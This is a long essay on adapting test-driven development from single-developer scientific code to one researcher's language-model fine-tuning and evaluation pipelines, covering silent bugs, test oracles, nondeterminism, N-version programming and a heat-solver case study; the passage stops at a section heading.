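# Test-driven development for single-developer scientific code, and whether it carries over to AI training and evaluation pipelines written by one researcher

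## The three-layer template and the pipelines it might be applied to

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes an automated test, watches it fail, and only then writes the code that makes it pass. The practice became popular in commercial software teams. Scientific software, by contrast, is often written by one person, who also runs it and draws conclusions from the output. Some artificial intelligence research now works this way too. A single researcher can write both a training pipeline, which turns data and a starting model into a trained model, and an evaluation pipeline, which gives a model questions and scores its answers. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small ChatGPT-style system, includes both pipelines in about 8,000 lines of code. According to Willison (2025), in *13th October 2025*, four hours and about $100 of rented hardware are enough to train a model that can more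 or less hold a conversation.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a released language model (trains it further) on a few thousand conversations and scores it before and after on 500 arithmetic problems. The scoring script rejects "1,200" where the answer key has "1200", and the fine-tuning mainly makes the model stop writing commas in numbers. Accuracy rises from 61% to 66%, and the researcher reports a five-point gain. The training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text, falls smoothly, nothing crashes, and nobody else reads the code, so the researcher needs some other way to find the error.

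Teschner (2020), in *A Practical Guide Towards Agile Test-Driven Development for Scientific Software Projects*, recommends keeping TDD for scientific code in general, dropping most of the team procedures that usually surround it, and testing in three layers. Teschner works in aerospace engineering, and the guide's worked example is a small heat-equation solver in C++. Whether the advice suits AI pipelines depends on how those pipelines go wrong.

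### The cycle and the layers

The TDD cycle has three steps. The programmer writes a test for something the program cannot yet do, and the test fails. The programmer then writes code until the test passes, and afterwards tidies the code, running the tests again after each change. Hähner, Alvarez and colleagues, who used TDD on a large quantum physics code, allow any means of passing the test, however ugly, because the tidying comes next (*DCA++*, 2019). Rilee and Clune, in *Towards Test Driven Development for Computational Science with pFUnit*, put a full cycle at under ten minutes. Watching the test fail in the first step matters because the programmer otherwise wouldn't know whether it can fail.

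The idea behind test-driven development predates the term. Teschner quotes a 1957 programming manual in which McCracken told programmers to calculate a check case by hand before they began to code.

To define the layers, Teschner borrows from the software writer Vladimir Khorikov, who defines a unit test as one that checks a small piece of code quickly and in isolation from everything else. "Small" usually means a single function, and "quickly" means milliseconds. Isolation means that if the function normally queries a database or a web service, the test supplies a fake one, called a mock. BSSw, a site on scientific software practice, estimates that hundreds of such tests, perhaps thousands, can run in under a second.

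An integration test is any test that breaks one of those conditions. It may test two functions together, or one function that is too slow to run with the fast tests. A system test runs the whole program on the job it was written for, with its real dependencies. In a linear algebra package, a unit test would cover transposing a matrix, an integration test would cover multiplying a matrix by a vector (which involves two classes), and a system test would cover solving a full system of equations.

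A program has more functions than classes and more classes than end-to-end uses, so one would expect many unit tests, fewer integration tests and very few system tests. Textbooks draw this as a pyramid. Teschner reports that scientific projects commonly have the reverse, which some call the ice cone, where nearly all testing consists of running the whole program and looking at the output. Such tests are slow and need a person to judge them, so nobody can repeat them after every edit. Some projects lack even these tests because they count the real run as the test. Lecture slides hosted by DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, warn against this: "Your production is not a system test!" A system test of a climate model is a small set-up of the model, run to test it. By the same standard, the fine-tuning run that goes into the paper is not a test of the fine-tuning code.

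### When the developer is the only user

Teschner's case for a solo version of TDD starts from the larger development methods it is usually part of. Scrum, the best known, divides work into sprints of two to four weeks and assigns roles, some of which one person cannot combine. An academic who programs between other duties can neither fill the roles nor keep to the sprints. Teschner concludes that the project management is not worth the effort in this setting, but that the testing cycle does not depend on it.

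In industry, the people who commission software are not the people who write it, so after the system tests someone outside the team checks the release against its requirements, and users try it in alpha, beta and acceptance tests. In academic code the developer is usually the user, and often the only one. Even in a grant-funded collaboration, the users tend to be on the development team. (Teschner leaves out open-source projects with a real outside public.) Developers are responsible for system tests and users for user tests, so when they are the same person the two kinds of test can merge, which gives the template its shape. Continuous integration, the practice of running all tests whenever anyone submits a change, also becomes simpler. A team needs a server for it, but one researcher, whose code may serve for a single paper, can run the suite on a laptop.

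This is a sensible way to save effort, but it loses one benefit of an outside tester, who may have a different idea of what the program should do. A researcher who wrongly believes that training should count every word of a conversation will write both code that does so and a test that confirms it. Hähner and colleagues work as a team and have an experienced developer review every change before it enters the main code. The solo template has no such reviewer, and writing the tests first does not replace one.

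Teschner's own literature review includes more unfavourable evidence than advocacy usually does. In favour of testing, it cites a Microsoft team of 32 people whose development time rose by 30% and whose defects fell by 20.9% after they moved from ad hoc to automated unit testing. But it also cites a survey of 235 practitioners that found little or no correlation between unit testing and code quality. A study of a two-million-line program found that test coverage, the share of code that the tests execute, explained only 9% of defects. An analysis of five agile projects found no test pyramid in any of them and reported no known scientific evidence for the pyramid.

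The coverage result is mainly evidence against using coverage as a target. A test can execute a line without checking that the line did the right thing, and Teschner already advises testing the core logic rather than aiming for a percentage. The missing pyramids are a bigger problem for the template. Teschner suggests that the five projects may have applied TDD inconsistently, which is possible, but offers no evidence. Teschner's better defence is that "integration test" is a catch-all category with unclear boundaries, which makes counting tests by layer doubtful. The template can drop the pyramid's exact proportions and keep the reason behind it, which is that people run fast tests often and slow ones rarely.

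Teschner also concedes, more importantly for AI, that system tests generally need manual checking, and the guide proposes generating a report for "a set of trained eyes" to inspect. But the merged system-and-user test is the layer that replaced all the outside testers, so the template relies most on the layer it has automated least. Even a trained inspector can catch only the problems that are visible in the report.

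*A pragmatic workflow for research software engineering in computational science* (2023) recommends starting with a failing test for the whole application rather than with unit tests, then working down and testing only the sub-algorithms that are new or that a publication relies on. It recommends this approach because no doctoral student can retrofit unit tests to a large inherited codebase. A researcher who fine-tunes models is in a similar position, with a few hundred lines of their own code on top of very large libraries.

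### The stages of a training pipeline

Silent bugs matter most here. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides bugs into crash bugs, which stop or hang the program, and silent bugs, which make it behave incorrectly without any error. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for checking PyTorch models, gives examples such as a running total of the loss that the program never resets, or inputs and labels that it shuffles separately, so that inputs get the wrong labels. Most of the silent bugs in its small sample were in the code around the model, which is the code a lone researcher is most likely to have written.

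*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training runs, and defines what "correct" means for each stage of a run. A fine-tuning pipeline goes through roughly these stages.

**Data.** The program loads the conversations, cleans them, splits them and shuffles them. Each answer has to stay with its own question.

**Chat template.** A language model reads one continuous text, so a fixed format called the chat template turns the conversation into text with markers that show who is speaking. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments the model processes. Conversations should have exactly the same format in training as in use. Wen and colleagues note that newer templates add blocks for reasoning and tool calls, and that training software can format these differently from the official template without raising an error.

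The model should usually learn to write the answers, not the user's questions, so the **loss mask** marks which tokens count towards the training loss. If the mask is off by one turn, the model learns to write the user's questions instead.

**Loss.** For each token that counts, the program takes the probability the model gave to the correct token, and averages the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

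Here mₜ is 1 if the mask includes token t and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of included tokens. The division by N is easy to get wrong when a batch does not fit in memory and the program has to split it into micro-batches and combine the results. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 included tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 90 with an average of 1.0. The correct loss is 110/100, or 1.1. Averaging the two averages gives 1.5 because the 10 tokens then count as much as the 90, and training continues despite the error.

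**Optimizer step.** The optimizer changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, at a rate the researcher sets and sometimes with different settings for different groups of parameters. *torchtest2* includes a model whose new output layer someone had accidentally frozen, along with everything else except a few normalization parameters.

The program saves the weights in a checkpoint, which other software later loads, often after more than one format conversion. According to Wen and colleagues, a faulty conversion can make that software load the wrong weights or serve a different model, usually without reporting an error.

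Through nearly all of this, the researcher watches only the loss curve. Wen and colleagues point out that a falling loss shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, but not that they were the right tokens or that the saved file holds the model that learned from them. A test by eye is at its weakest here because the curve looks the same with or without these errors.

### The stages of an evaluation pipeline

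An evaluation is a shorter program but a riskier one, because its output is the number that goes into the paper. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses, which are reusable programs that run many evaluations in a common way, and divided the harnesses' work into provisioning, specification, execution, assessment and reporting. Evaluating a single arithmetic problem is simpler. The program writes a prompt, the model generates a reply, and the program extracts an answer and marks it. At the end, the program aggregates the marks.

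The prompt contains the question, some instructions and, again, a chat template. It has to match the code that extracts and scores the answer. If the instructions ask for the answer on the last line but the extraction code looks for a box, a model that follows the instructions will be marked wrong even when its answer is correct. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a set of guidelines from a shared repository of evaluation code, tells developers to keep prompts, tools and scoring consistent.

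Generation can fail silently even though the researcher normally leaves it to established inference software. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in two such packages, vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid on the surface while benchmark performance dropped. Reading a sample of replies is the natural precaution, but it would not necessarily catch these errors.

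The scorer has two parts, extraction and marking. Extraction often uses a regular expression (a search pattern) to pick the final number out of a paragraph. Marking compares the extracted answer with the answer key, and can wrongly reject "1,200" if the key has "1200". Inspect Evals recommends normalizing spaces, letter case and format before the comparison unless the task demands an exact match. It also recommends writing unit tests for the search patterns, including odd cases.

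Even an average can be wrong when researchers put each question to a model several times, as they often do. Inspect, the framework these guidelines were written for, by default averages each question's main score over the repetitions before summarizing over questions, but it does not average values that a developer has stored in the metadata. A custom metric that reads its scores from the metadata will work on a trial run with one repetition but give wrong results with more.

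Zhao and colleagues point out that such faults persist because an evaluation returns a continuous score rather than passing or failing like an ordinary test, so a software fault may appear only as a small shift in the score. In the arithmetic example, 25 wrongly marked answers out of 500 would account for the whole published gain.

None of this shows whether the arithmetic problems measure anything worth measuring. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the validity of a benchmark from the reliability of the software that runs it. Rilee and Clune draw a similar line for simulations, between validation, which checks whether the model matches reality, and verification, which checks whether the code does what the scientist intended. TDD is a tool for verification, so a researcher's code could pass every test even if the benchmark is worthless.

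### What has to be true for the template to transfer

Teschner's template can work on these pipelines only if the researcher can isolate the pieces, can repeat the tests without using too much time or compute, and knows the right answer at each layer.

How easily code can be isolated for testing depends partly on how it is written. The chat template, the mask and the scorer can each be a plain function that takes text and returns text or numbers, which makes them about as suitable for unit tests as a matrix transpose. They become hard to unit test when they are buried in the middle of one long training script. Rilee and Clune think the habit of burying code this way, rather than anything peculiar to science, is much of the reason scientists find their code untestable. The model is slow and its output can vary, but a test of the surrounding code can replace it with a stand-in that returns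 fixed replies, as Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* instructs contributors to do.

Wen and colleagues argue that a part that passes its tests in isolation can still fail in a particular run, because whether a fault appears depends on the run's combination of model, settings and libraries. They cite a study of deep-learning software in which half of the dependency bugs surfaced in a different package from the one that introduced them. If that is typical, a training pipeline needs more tests in the middle layer than the pyramid calls for.

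The two pipelines differ in how much time and money a run takes. A scorer runs in microseconds. Small machine-learning projects can also have a full test suite that runs quickly. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes a framework whose 96 unit tests take about three minutes on a laptop, and its developers run them at every change. Four hours and $100 is very little for training a chat model from scratch, but far too much to spend after each edit. The usual remedy is to separate quick tests from slow or expensive ones. Hähner and colleagues run their fast tests constantly and the extensive ones before merging new code. Inspect Evals leaves its slow tests off by default, and its maintainers ask contributors to try an evaluation on about ten samples before submitting it.

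For training, the compute-heavy test has to be a scaled-down run. Wen and colleagues run a single step on the first few layers of the real model, then do separate 100-step runs with the full recipe, because some faults appear only at full depth or after many steps. Finding these faults late wastes GPU time. According to figures Wen and colleagues cite from one Microsoft platform, failures during model evaluation accounted for 24% of a sample of failed jobs and 81% of the GPU time those jobs had used.

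A test also needs a right answer, and programmers call whatever supplies it a test oracle. Rilee and Clune describe oracles as use cases with known answers. These are easy to find at the bottom layer, where a researcher can write out the correct mask for a two-turn conversation by hand. The middle layer takes a little ingenuity. For example, a researcher can train for one step with the learning rate at zero and check that the exported weights exactly equal the original ones. The top layer usually has no oracle. Teschner's solver can be checked against an exact solution, but the researcher ran the fine-tuning experiment because nobody knows what accuracy the model should reach on 500 arithmetic problems.

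Rilee and Clune reply that scientists may not know how the whole system should behave, but they do know what each step should do and can check the code step by step to an appropriate tolerance. This is persuasive for the individual steps, and it makes more of the template usable than one might expect. It helps less with the connections between steps, where Wen and colleagues locate much of the trouble. Where Hähner and colleagues cannot put unit tests in place, they fall back on no-change tests, which check that the whole program still gives the results it gave before. But a no-change test will preserve any bug that was present when someone recorded those results, and a script that one person wrote last week for one paper has no trusted earlier results to compare against.

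## Theory: what can stand in for a known right answer

Weyuker described the fine-tuning researcher's difficulty in 1982, calling programs written to find an unknown answer "non-testable". The term overstates the case a little, because one can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. For example, an accuracy of 140% is wrong, and so is an accuracy that changes when someone shuffles the questions.

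Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. A specified oracle comes from a formal specification. A derived oracle comes from other sources, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or a separately written one. An implicit oracle requires no knowledge of the program's purpose, because a crash is wrong in almost any program. Without any of these, a person has to judge the output. Few researchers write a formal specification of a fine-tuning script, and implicit oracles miss silent bugs almost by definition. Nobody can inspect the output by eye after every edit either, so a lone researcher has to rely mostly on derived oracles.

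Formally, an oracle D is a function that accepts or rejects a test run, though it may give no verdict on some runs. Barr and colleagues compare it with an imaginary oracle G that is always right. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that it accepts only correct behaviour. An unsound oracle misses bugs. D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts all correct behaviour. An incomplete oracle raises false alarms. Oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore defines an oracle more loosely, as a tool that helps a tester decide whether the program passed.

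No single oracle works for every bug, either. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing*, by Zhang and colleagues, divides silent bugs in deep-learning libraries into nine types and finds a fully general oracle for only one, wrong gradients. A tester can check a gradient by changing a parameter slightly and comparing the resulting change in the loss with the change calculated from the gradient. For the other eight types, someone has to work out the correct behaviour case by case.

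### Whether the code is right and whether the model is good

A software test can show whether the code computes what the researcher specified, but not whether the trained model is good or the benchmark worthwhile. Suppose the researcher from the arithmetic example writes a test that requires accuracy after fine-tuning to exceed the original 61%. That test would fail on correct code if the training data were useless, and it could pass even if the scorer still rejects "1,200".

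Statistical significance doesn't separate the two questions either. If we treat the two evaluations as independent samples of 500 problems, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about three points. The five-point gain is then 1.6 standard deviations, and a careful researcher would want more problems. With 5,000 problems the same gain would be more than five standard deviations, but the comma fault could still account for all of it, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

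The result of a software test should therefore not depend on the model's quality. This is easy to arrange for a scorer, because the researcher can replace the model with a stub model, a trivial program whose answers are known in advance, and so work out the correct score beforehand. For training code, the researcher can check one step, or one property of a step, whose correct result does not depend on how much the model learns.

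### Six substitutes for a right answer

A **closed-form result** is a result the researcher can work out on paper. If a model gives the same probability to each of V possible tokens, its loss is ln V whatever the text, or 10.82 for a vocabulary of 50,000. The researcher can force this case by setting the output layer to zero. To test the scoring code, the researcher can use a stub model that answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. The pipeline should then report an accuracy of exactly 0.300.

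The special properties that make such cases easy to calculate can also hide faults. When every token has a loss of ln V, averaging over the wrong tokens also gives ln V. The training test therefore passes even if the mask is off by a turn or the program averages its micro-batches wrongly. The scoring test has a different weakness. Because the researcher decides how a stub writes its answers, the test can miss faults in how the scorer handles answers written differently. For example, if the stub never writes a comma, the test cannot reveal that the scorer mishandles commas.

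An **invariant** is a property that every correct output has. Weights that the researcher froze should be identical before and after a training step. In an evaluation, the answers marked right, marked wrong and left unread should add up to the number of questions. These checks need so little computation that they can stay on during real experiments, but they are weak, because a scorer that marks every answer wrong still produces the correct total. Looking for invariants by watching what the program does is also risky. Some tools propose properties that held in every observed run and leave a person to discard the false ones. Barr and colleagues cite a study of one such tool in which users misclassified half of the incorrect proposals.

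A **metamorphic relation** connects the outputs of two or more runs, so a tester can check it without knowing the correct output of any of them. Barr and colleagues illustrate it with the exponential function. Since eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1, a program p that computes eˣ should satisfy p(0.3) × p(−0.3) = 1. In training, splitting a batch into micro-batches should leave the combined loss and gradient the same, apart from rounding. The faulty program that turned a loss of 1.1 into 1.5 would fail this check. In scoring, shuffling the questions or adding a trailing space after each answer should not change the accuracy. A relation can also be an inequality. Testers have checked search engines by requiring that a search for either of two things return at least as many pages as a search for one of them.

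Metamorphic relations suit AI pipelines well because researchers know many changes that should not affect the result. However, an incorrect program can still satisfy a relation. In the exponential example, a program that always returns 1 satisfies it, and so does one that computes 2ˣ. Similarly, a program that doubles every loss passes the micro-batch test. The researcher therefore needs several relations that different errors would violate, preferably along with a closed-form case to check the actual value.

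A **reference implementation** is a separately written program for the same computation. Davis and Weyuker introduced the idea for non-testable programs and called it a pseudo-oracle. A researcher can write the masked loss as a slow loop over tokens and compare its output with that of the fast version in the training pipeline. To check a scorer, the researcher can run one from an established evaluation harness on the same saved replies and look at every case where the two scorers disagree.

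Two numerical programs rarely agree to the last digit, so the comparison needs a tolerance. A guessed tolerance may be loose enough to hide bugs or tight enough to reject correct code. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) checks training code that spreads a model over many GPUs against a reference version that runs on one, and it derives the tolerance from the reference. It runs the reference twice, the second time with the input changed by about machine epsilon, the relative rounding error of the number format. The change in each layer's output shows how much difference rounding alone could explain, and a larger discrepancy in the code under test suggests a bug. A fixed tolerance would fail because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and different parts of the model use different precisions. Plumbline, the Amazon system, also bases its bounds on measured noise.

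The finer comparison saves a lot of time. In one faulty program that Jiang and colleagues studied, the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to drift 3% from the correct curve. TTrace collects its measurements in a single step.

A reference can only reveal bugs that it doesn't share with the code it checks. Zhang and colleagues found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, the library most such research runs on. Comparing CPU results with GPU results would have missed 96% of them, because logic faults behave the same way on both devices.

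A test can use **stored earlier output** as its oracle, as Hähner and colleagues' no-change tests do. The researcher saves the losses from the first ten steps of a tiny training run, or the marks for fifty saved replies, and a later run has to match them. Such tests preserve any faults in the stored output, and how to read a failure depends on why the code changed. Barr and colleagues separate changes that leave the required behaviour alone from changes to the requirements themselves. Speeding up the data loader, for example, should leave the losses unchanged. If the researcher decides that "1,200" should count as correct, some stored marks have to change, and a person must check that only those marks did. Regenerating the whole file whenever the test fails would accept new errors along with the intended changes.

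A **statistical bound** applies when the correct output is random but its distribution is known. Dropout, a common training technique, sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero. At a rate of 10%, it should zero about 100,000 values out of a million, with a standard deviation of 300, so a count of 103,000 suggests a fault. A count close to 100,000 doesn't show that the program chose the values independently, or that it switches dropout off during evaluation.

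### How wide to make the bound

Suppose a stub model guesses at random on 1,000 questions with four options each. The expected score is 0.25, and if the guesses are independent the standard deviation of the score is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25 × 0.75/1000) = 0.0137

A test with a tolerance of three standard deviations accepts scores from 0.209 to 0.291, and correct code fails it about 0.27% of the time. Narrowing the tolerance to two standard deviations catches more faults, but correct code then fails 4.6% of the time. The table shows this trade-off for a fault that raises the expected score to 0.27 and for one that raises it to 0.30, as happens when the scorer marks one wrong answer in fifteen as correct. The figures use the normal approximation.

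| Guesses | Accepted scores | False alarms | Misses the fault at 0.27 | Misses the fault at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.223 to 0.277 | 4.6% | 70% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.209 to 0.291 | 0.27% | 93% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.237 to 0.263 | 0.27% | 6% | almost never |

No setting works well for the smaller fault with 1,000 guesses, but the problem mostly goes away with 10,000. A stub's guesses take almost no time to generate, so the researcher should use more of them. The trade-off is much harder to avoid when each answer comes from a real model and takes seconds of GPU time.

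False alarms also add up over a suite. If each of k independent checks raises a false alarm with probability α, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. Twenty checks at 1% each give a false alarm in 18% of runs, while at 0.1% each they give one in 2%. Somebody who runs the suite ten times a day would see about one false alarm every five days at the 0.1% rate. At the 1% rate they would see nearly two a day, and would soon stop investigating failures. The 5% threshold usual in published statistics would raise far too many false alarms in a test that runs after every edit.

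The researcher can avoid repeated false alarms by fixing the seed, the number that determines which pseudo-random values a program draws. The stub then makes the same guesses every time, and the test gives the same result until somebody changes the code. This is legitimate as long as the researcher doesn't try seeds until one passes.

A test with a well-chosen bound can still pass when the scorer is completely broken. Suppose the stub writes its guesses as "Answer: C", and the scorer takes the first capital letter from A to D. It will always take the "A" in "Answer". If A is the right option for a quarter of the questions, the score is 0.25 and the test passes, although the scorer never extracts the stub's guesses. A second stub that always returns the correct option exposes the fault, because it also scores 0.25 when it should score 1.

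### Why equal seeds can give unequal results

Stored outputs and exact comparisons rely on the same program giving the same output for the same input. Neither fixing the seed nor setting the model's temperature to zero guarantees this. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, yet *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different completions.

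Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds very long lists of numbers, often in formats with far fewer digits, so the order affects its results too.

The order of the additions varies mainly because the batch changes. Inference software processes several requests together, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different input sizes (*LLM-42*, 2026). On a busy server, the batch depends on who else is sending requests. Each calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the researcher does not control which batch a question lands in. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects the popular explanation that the order varies mainly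 because a GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable sequence. In a passage quoted in Willison's *11th September 2025* (2025), the company argues that a model generating text usually has no step in which threads add to a shared total as they finish.

Most of these differences are in the last digit and have no effect. But when two tokens are almost tied for first place, a tiny change can swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) evaluated one checkpoint twice, two days apart, at temperature zero with identical settings, and none of 160 completions matched exactly. The suspected cause is the first token, an arbitrary reference number for which many candidates were nearly tied.

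Changing the hardware has similar effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version all changed the responses, especially in reasoning models, where an early difference spreads through a long chain of thought. *Instability Floors* (2026) cites accuracy differences of up to nine points from hardware and batching alone, nearly twice the gain in the arithmetic example. In the same paper, though, three of the four small models run locally showed no disagreement between repeated runs at temperature zero.

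*Dating the Model* (2026) identifies software that silently puts the current date into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. An exact comparison with yesterday's output could then fail because the prompt has changed, even if the arithmetic is reproducible.

A researcher who needs identical text can now get it on some systems. Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, and with them all 1,000 completions were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used inference package, built on that work. *GYROval* reports that throughput falls by roughly a third, which is tolerable in a small test, and that hosted services don't guarantee identical text.

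Most tests don't need the model to produce identical text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends testing for identical text only where it is itself a requirement, and otherwise comparing task performance under paired conditions, which means giving both versions the same questions and comparing the results question by question. The total alone can mislead, since *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) found, in a less common type of language model, that individual answers flipped while overall accuracy hardly changed. The code around the model doesn't have this problem, so a researcher can save a set of replies once and require the scorer to mark them the same way every time.

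### When one person writes both the code and the test

All of these oracles depend on somebody's judgement. In a solo project, that person also wrote the code, so one misunderstanding can end up in both the program and its test. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether a second, independent author would solve this problem.

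Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested "gold" version. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases.

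If program i fails on a given case with probability pᵢ and the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails is P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ). The chance that exactly one fails is P₁ = P₀ Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), so the chance that two or more fail on the same case is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this formula predicts about 127 shared failures in a million cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data. The actual number was 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

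Some of the mistakes were slips, such as writing y[i] where the program needed y[j]. The mistakes that more than one programmer made were generally more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these shared mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge rather than to the specification. They also suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may remove the slips but leave the shared misconceptions. If so, the faults that survive a good test suite are the ones a second programmer is most likely to repeat.

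Their tables also show that how well a second program works as a reference depends heavily on who wrote it. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on the same 323 plus 613 others. Checking the Virginia program against the Californian one might have exposed none of the 323 failures, since both may have given the same wrong outputs. Any of the six programs that never failed would have exposed all of them.

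A researcher can now get a second implementation from a coding agent instead of a colleague. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that five agent systems wrote in three programming languages. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 shared failures would have been expected, but there were 429. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same. Using different languages gave little protection. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

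Second versions are still useful. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. A test doesn't even need a majority, because one disagreement is enough to make the researcher investigate. Both experiments used a single specification, and Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs. However, their programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, which is close to what a lone researcher writes for a fine-tuning project.

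The objection is therefore correct about misconceptions but mostly wrong about slips. Working out an expected mask by hand is different from writing the code that produces it, so the same typing error is unlikely to appear in both. But if the researcher mistakenly believes that the user's words should count towards the loss, the hand-written mask will include them, and so will a stored output, a second implementation by the same person, and a version by a coding agent that the researcher has told to count every word.

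Mathematical relations and bounds do not depend on the researcher's beliefs, but they can only reveal errors that violate them. Random guessing among four options scores 0.25 on average, whatever the researcher believes about chat formats. Micro-batches should combine correctly under any mask, so a test of that relation can pass even when the mask is wrong.

Code that other people wrote for their own purposes is a stronger check. If published training code masks the user's turns and the researcher's code does not, a token-by-token comparison will show the difference, and the researcher then has to find out which is right. This need not take much work, since the outside code may already exist. Regehr points out that there are already dozens of independent C compilers, for example. But the outside code has to be independent in the part under test. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation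 of Language-Model Training*, warn that six programs calling the same numerical routines test the arithmetic only once.

Reading a sample of the replies marked wrong is a simpler check, and it suits the comma fault because that fault comes from a reply the researcher never imagined. At 61% accuracy on 500 problems, the scorer marks 195 replies wrong. If 25 of those are correct answers with commas, a researcher who reads 30 of the 195, chosen at random, has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

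## A worked demonstration: a heat solver and a small fine-tuning project

Teschner demonstrates the three-layer template on a small C++ library that solves the heat equation in one dimension,

Γ d²T/dx² = 0

where T is the temperature at position x along a rod and Γ is the conductivity. The rod has length 1, with a temperature of 0 at one end and 1 at the other. The program divides it into 100 cells, which turns the equation into 100 linear equations, and solves those with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure built from a handful of vector and matrix operations.

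### A solver with ten tests

Teschner lists six operations that the solver needs and writes the tests for them first. One test multiplies the vector (1, 2, 3) by 2 and checks that the result is (2, 4, 6). It fails because there is no vector class yet to compile against. Teschner then writes the class, and the test passes within 10 milliseconds.

A failure of that kind shows that the code is missing, but gives little evidence that the test would reject a wrong implementation. The class printed in the guide has a fault that this test misses. Computing 2 * v works on a copy of the vector, but computing v * 2 overwrites v itself, and the test only tries 2 * v. Conjugate gradient uses the same search direction several times in each iteration, so multiplying it with the vector first could corrupt the solution. A test that computes v * 2 and then checks that v has not changed would catch this.

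The finished suite has seven unit tests, two integration tests (a matrix times a vector, and conjugate gradient on a system of equations) and one system test, which solves the whole heat problem and compares the result with the exact answer, T(x) = x. It passes if the norm of the error (the square root of the summed squared errors over the 100 cells) is below 10⁻⁸. The system test is the slowest of the ten at 0.12 seconds, and the whole suite takes about 0.2 seconds.

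The tests execute 94.6% of the library's lines, and the rest belong to a function that prints a vector for debugging. But that figure covers only the linear algebra. The only physics code, which turns the heat equation into a matrix, is in the system test itself. If someone copies that code into a real heat program, the test will not check the copy.

The system test can catch some serious mistakes, such as a sign error in the guide's printed version of the discretised equation. The printed version has coefficients of the same sign for a cell and its two neighbours, but the neighbours should have the opposite sign, as they do in the test code. A program written from the printed equation would get the wrong sign for the temperature in every second cell, and the error norm would be about 8.

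However, a test against this exact answer misses two kinds of error. The program approximates the second derivative by (Tᵢ₋₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₊₁)/h², where h is the cell width. The leading error of this central scheme is proportional to h² and to the fourth derivative of T, which is zero for a straight line. The scheme therefore reproduces T(x) = x exactly on five cells as well as on 100, and the test cannot detect any discretisation error. It also cannot detect a wrong conductivity, because Γ multiplies every term and cancels.

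A constant heat source would make a better test. With Γ = 1, both ends at 0 and the equation d²T/dx² + 2 = 0, the exact answer is T(x) = x(1 − x). Teschner's scheme would then give temperatures that are too high by h²/4 in every cell, because of how it treats the two ends. That error is 0.000025 with 100 cells and a quarter as much with 200. A test can check that the error falls by a factor of four. It would also check the conductivity, because the temperatures are now inversely proportional to Γ.

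The case study shows that one person can build a small solver this way without much overhead. But we cannot tell from it whether the tests made the solver better, because Teschner did not count the bugs they caught or write a second version without them.

### The same template for fine-tuning and scoring

The project below is an invented counterpart for AI. A researcher fine-tunes a small chat model on conversations and scores it on four-option multiple-choice questions. The code is written in Python with PyTorch and tested with pytest, whose `approx` function allows for rounding. Each test first fails on a plausible wrong version of the code, which is more informative than failing because the function doesn't exist yet. As in Teschner's examples, the faults were chosen to suit the tests, so catching them is no evidence of how many unforeseen bugs the tests would catch.

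### Unit tests: the loss mask and the extractor

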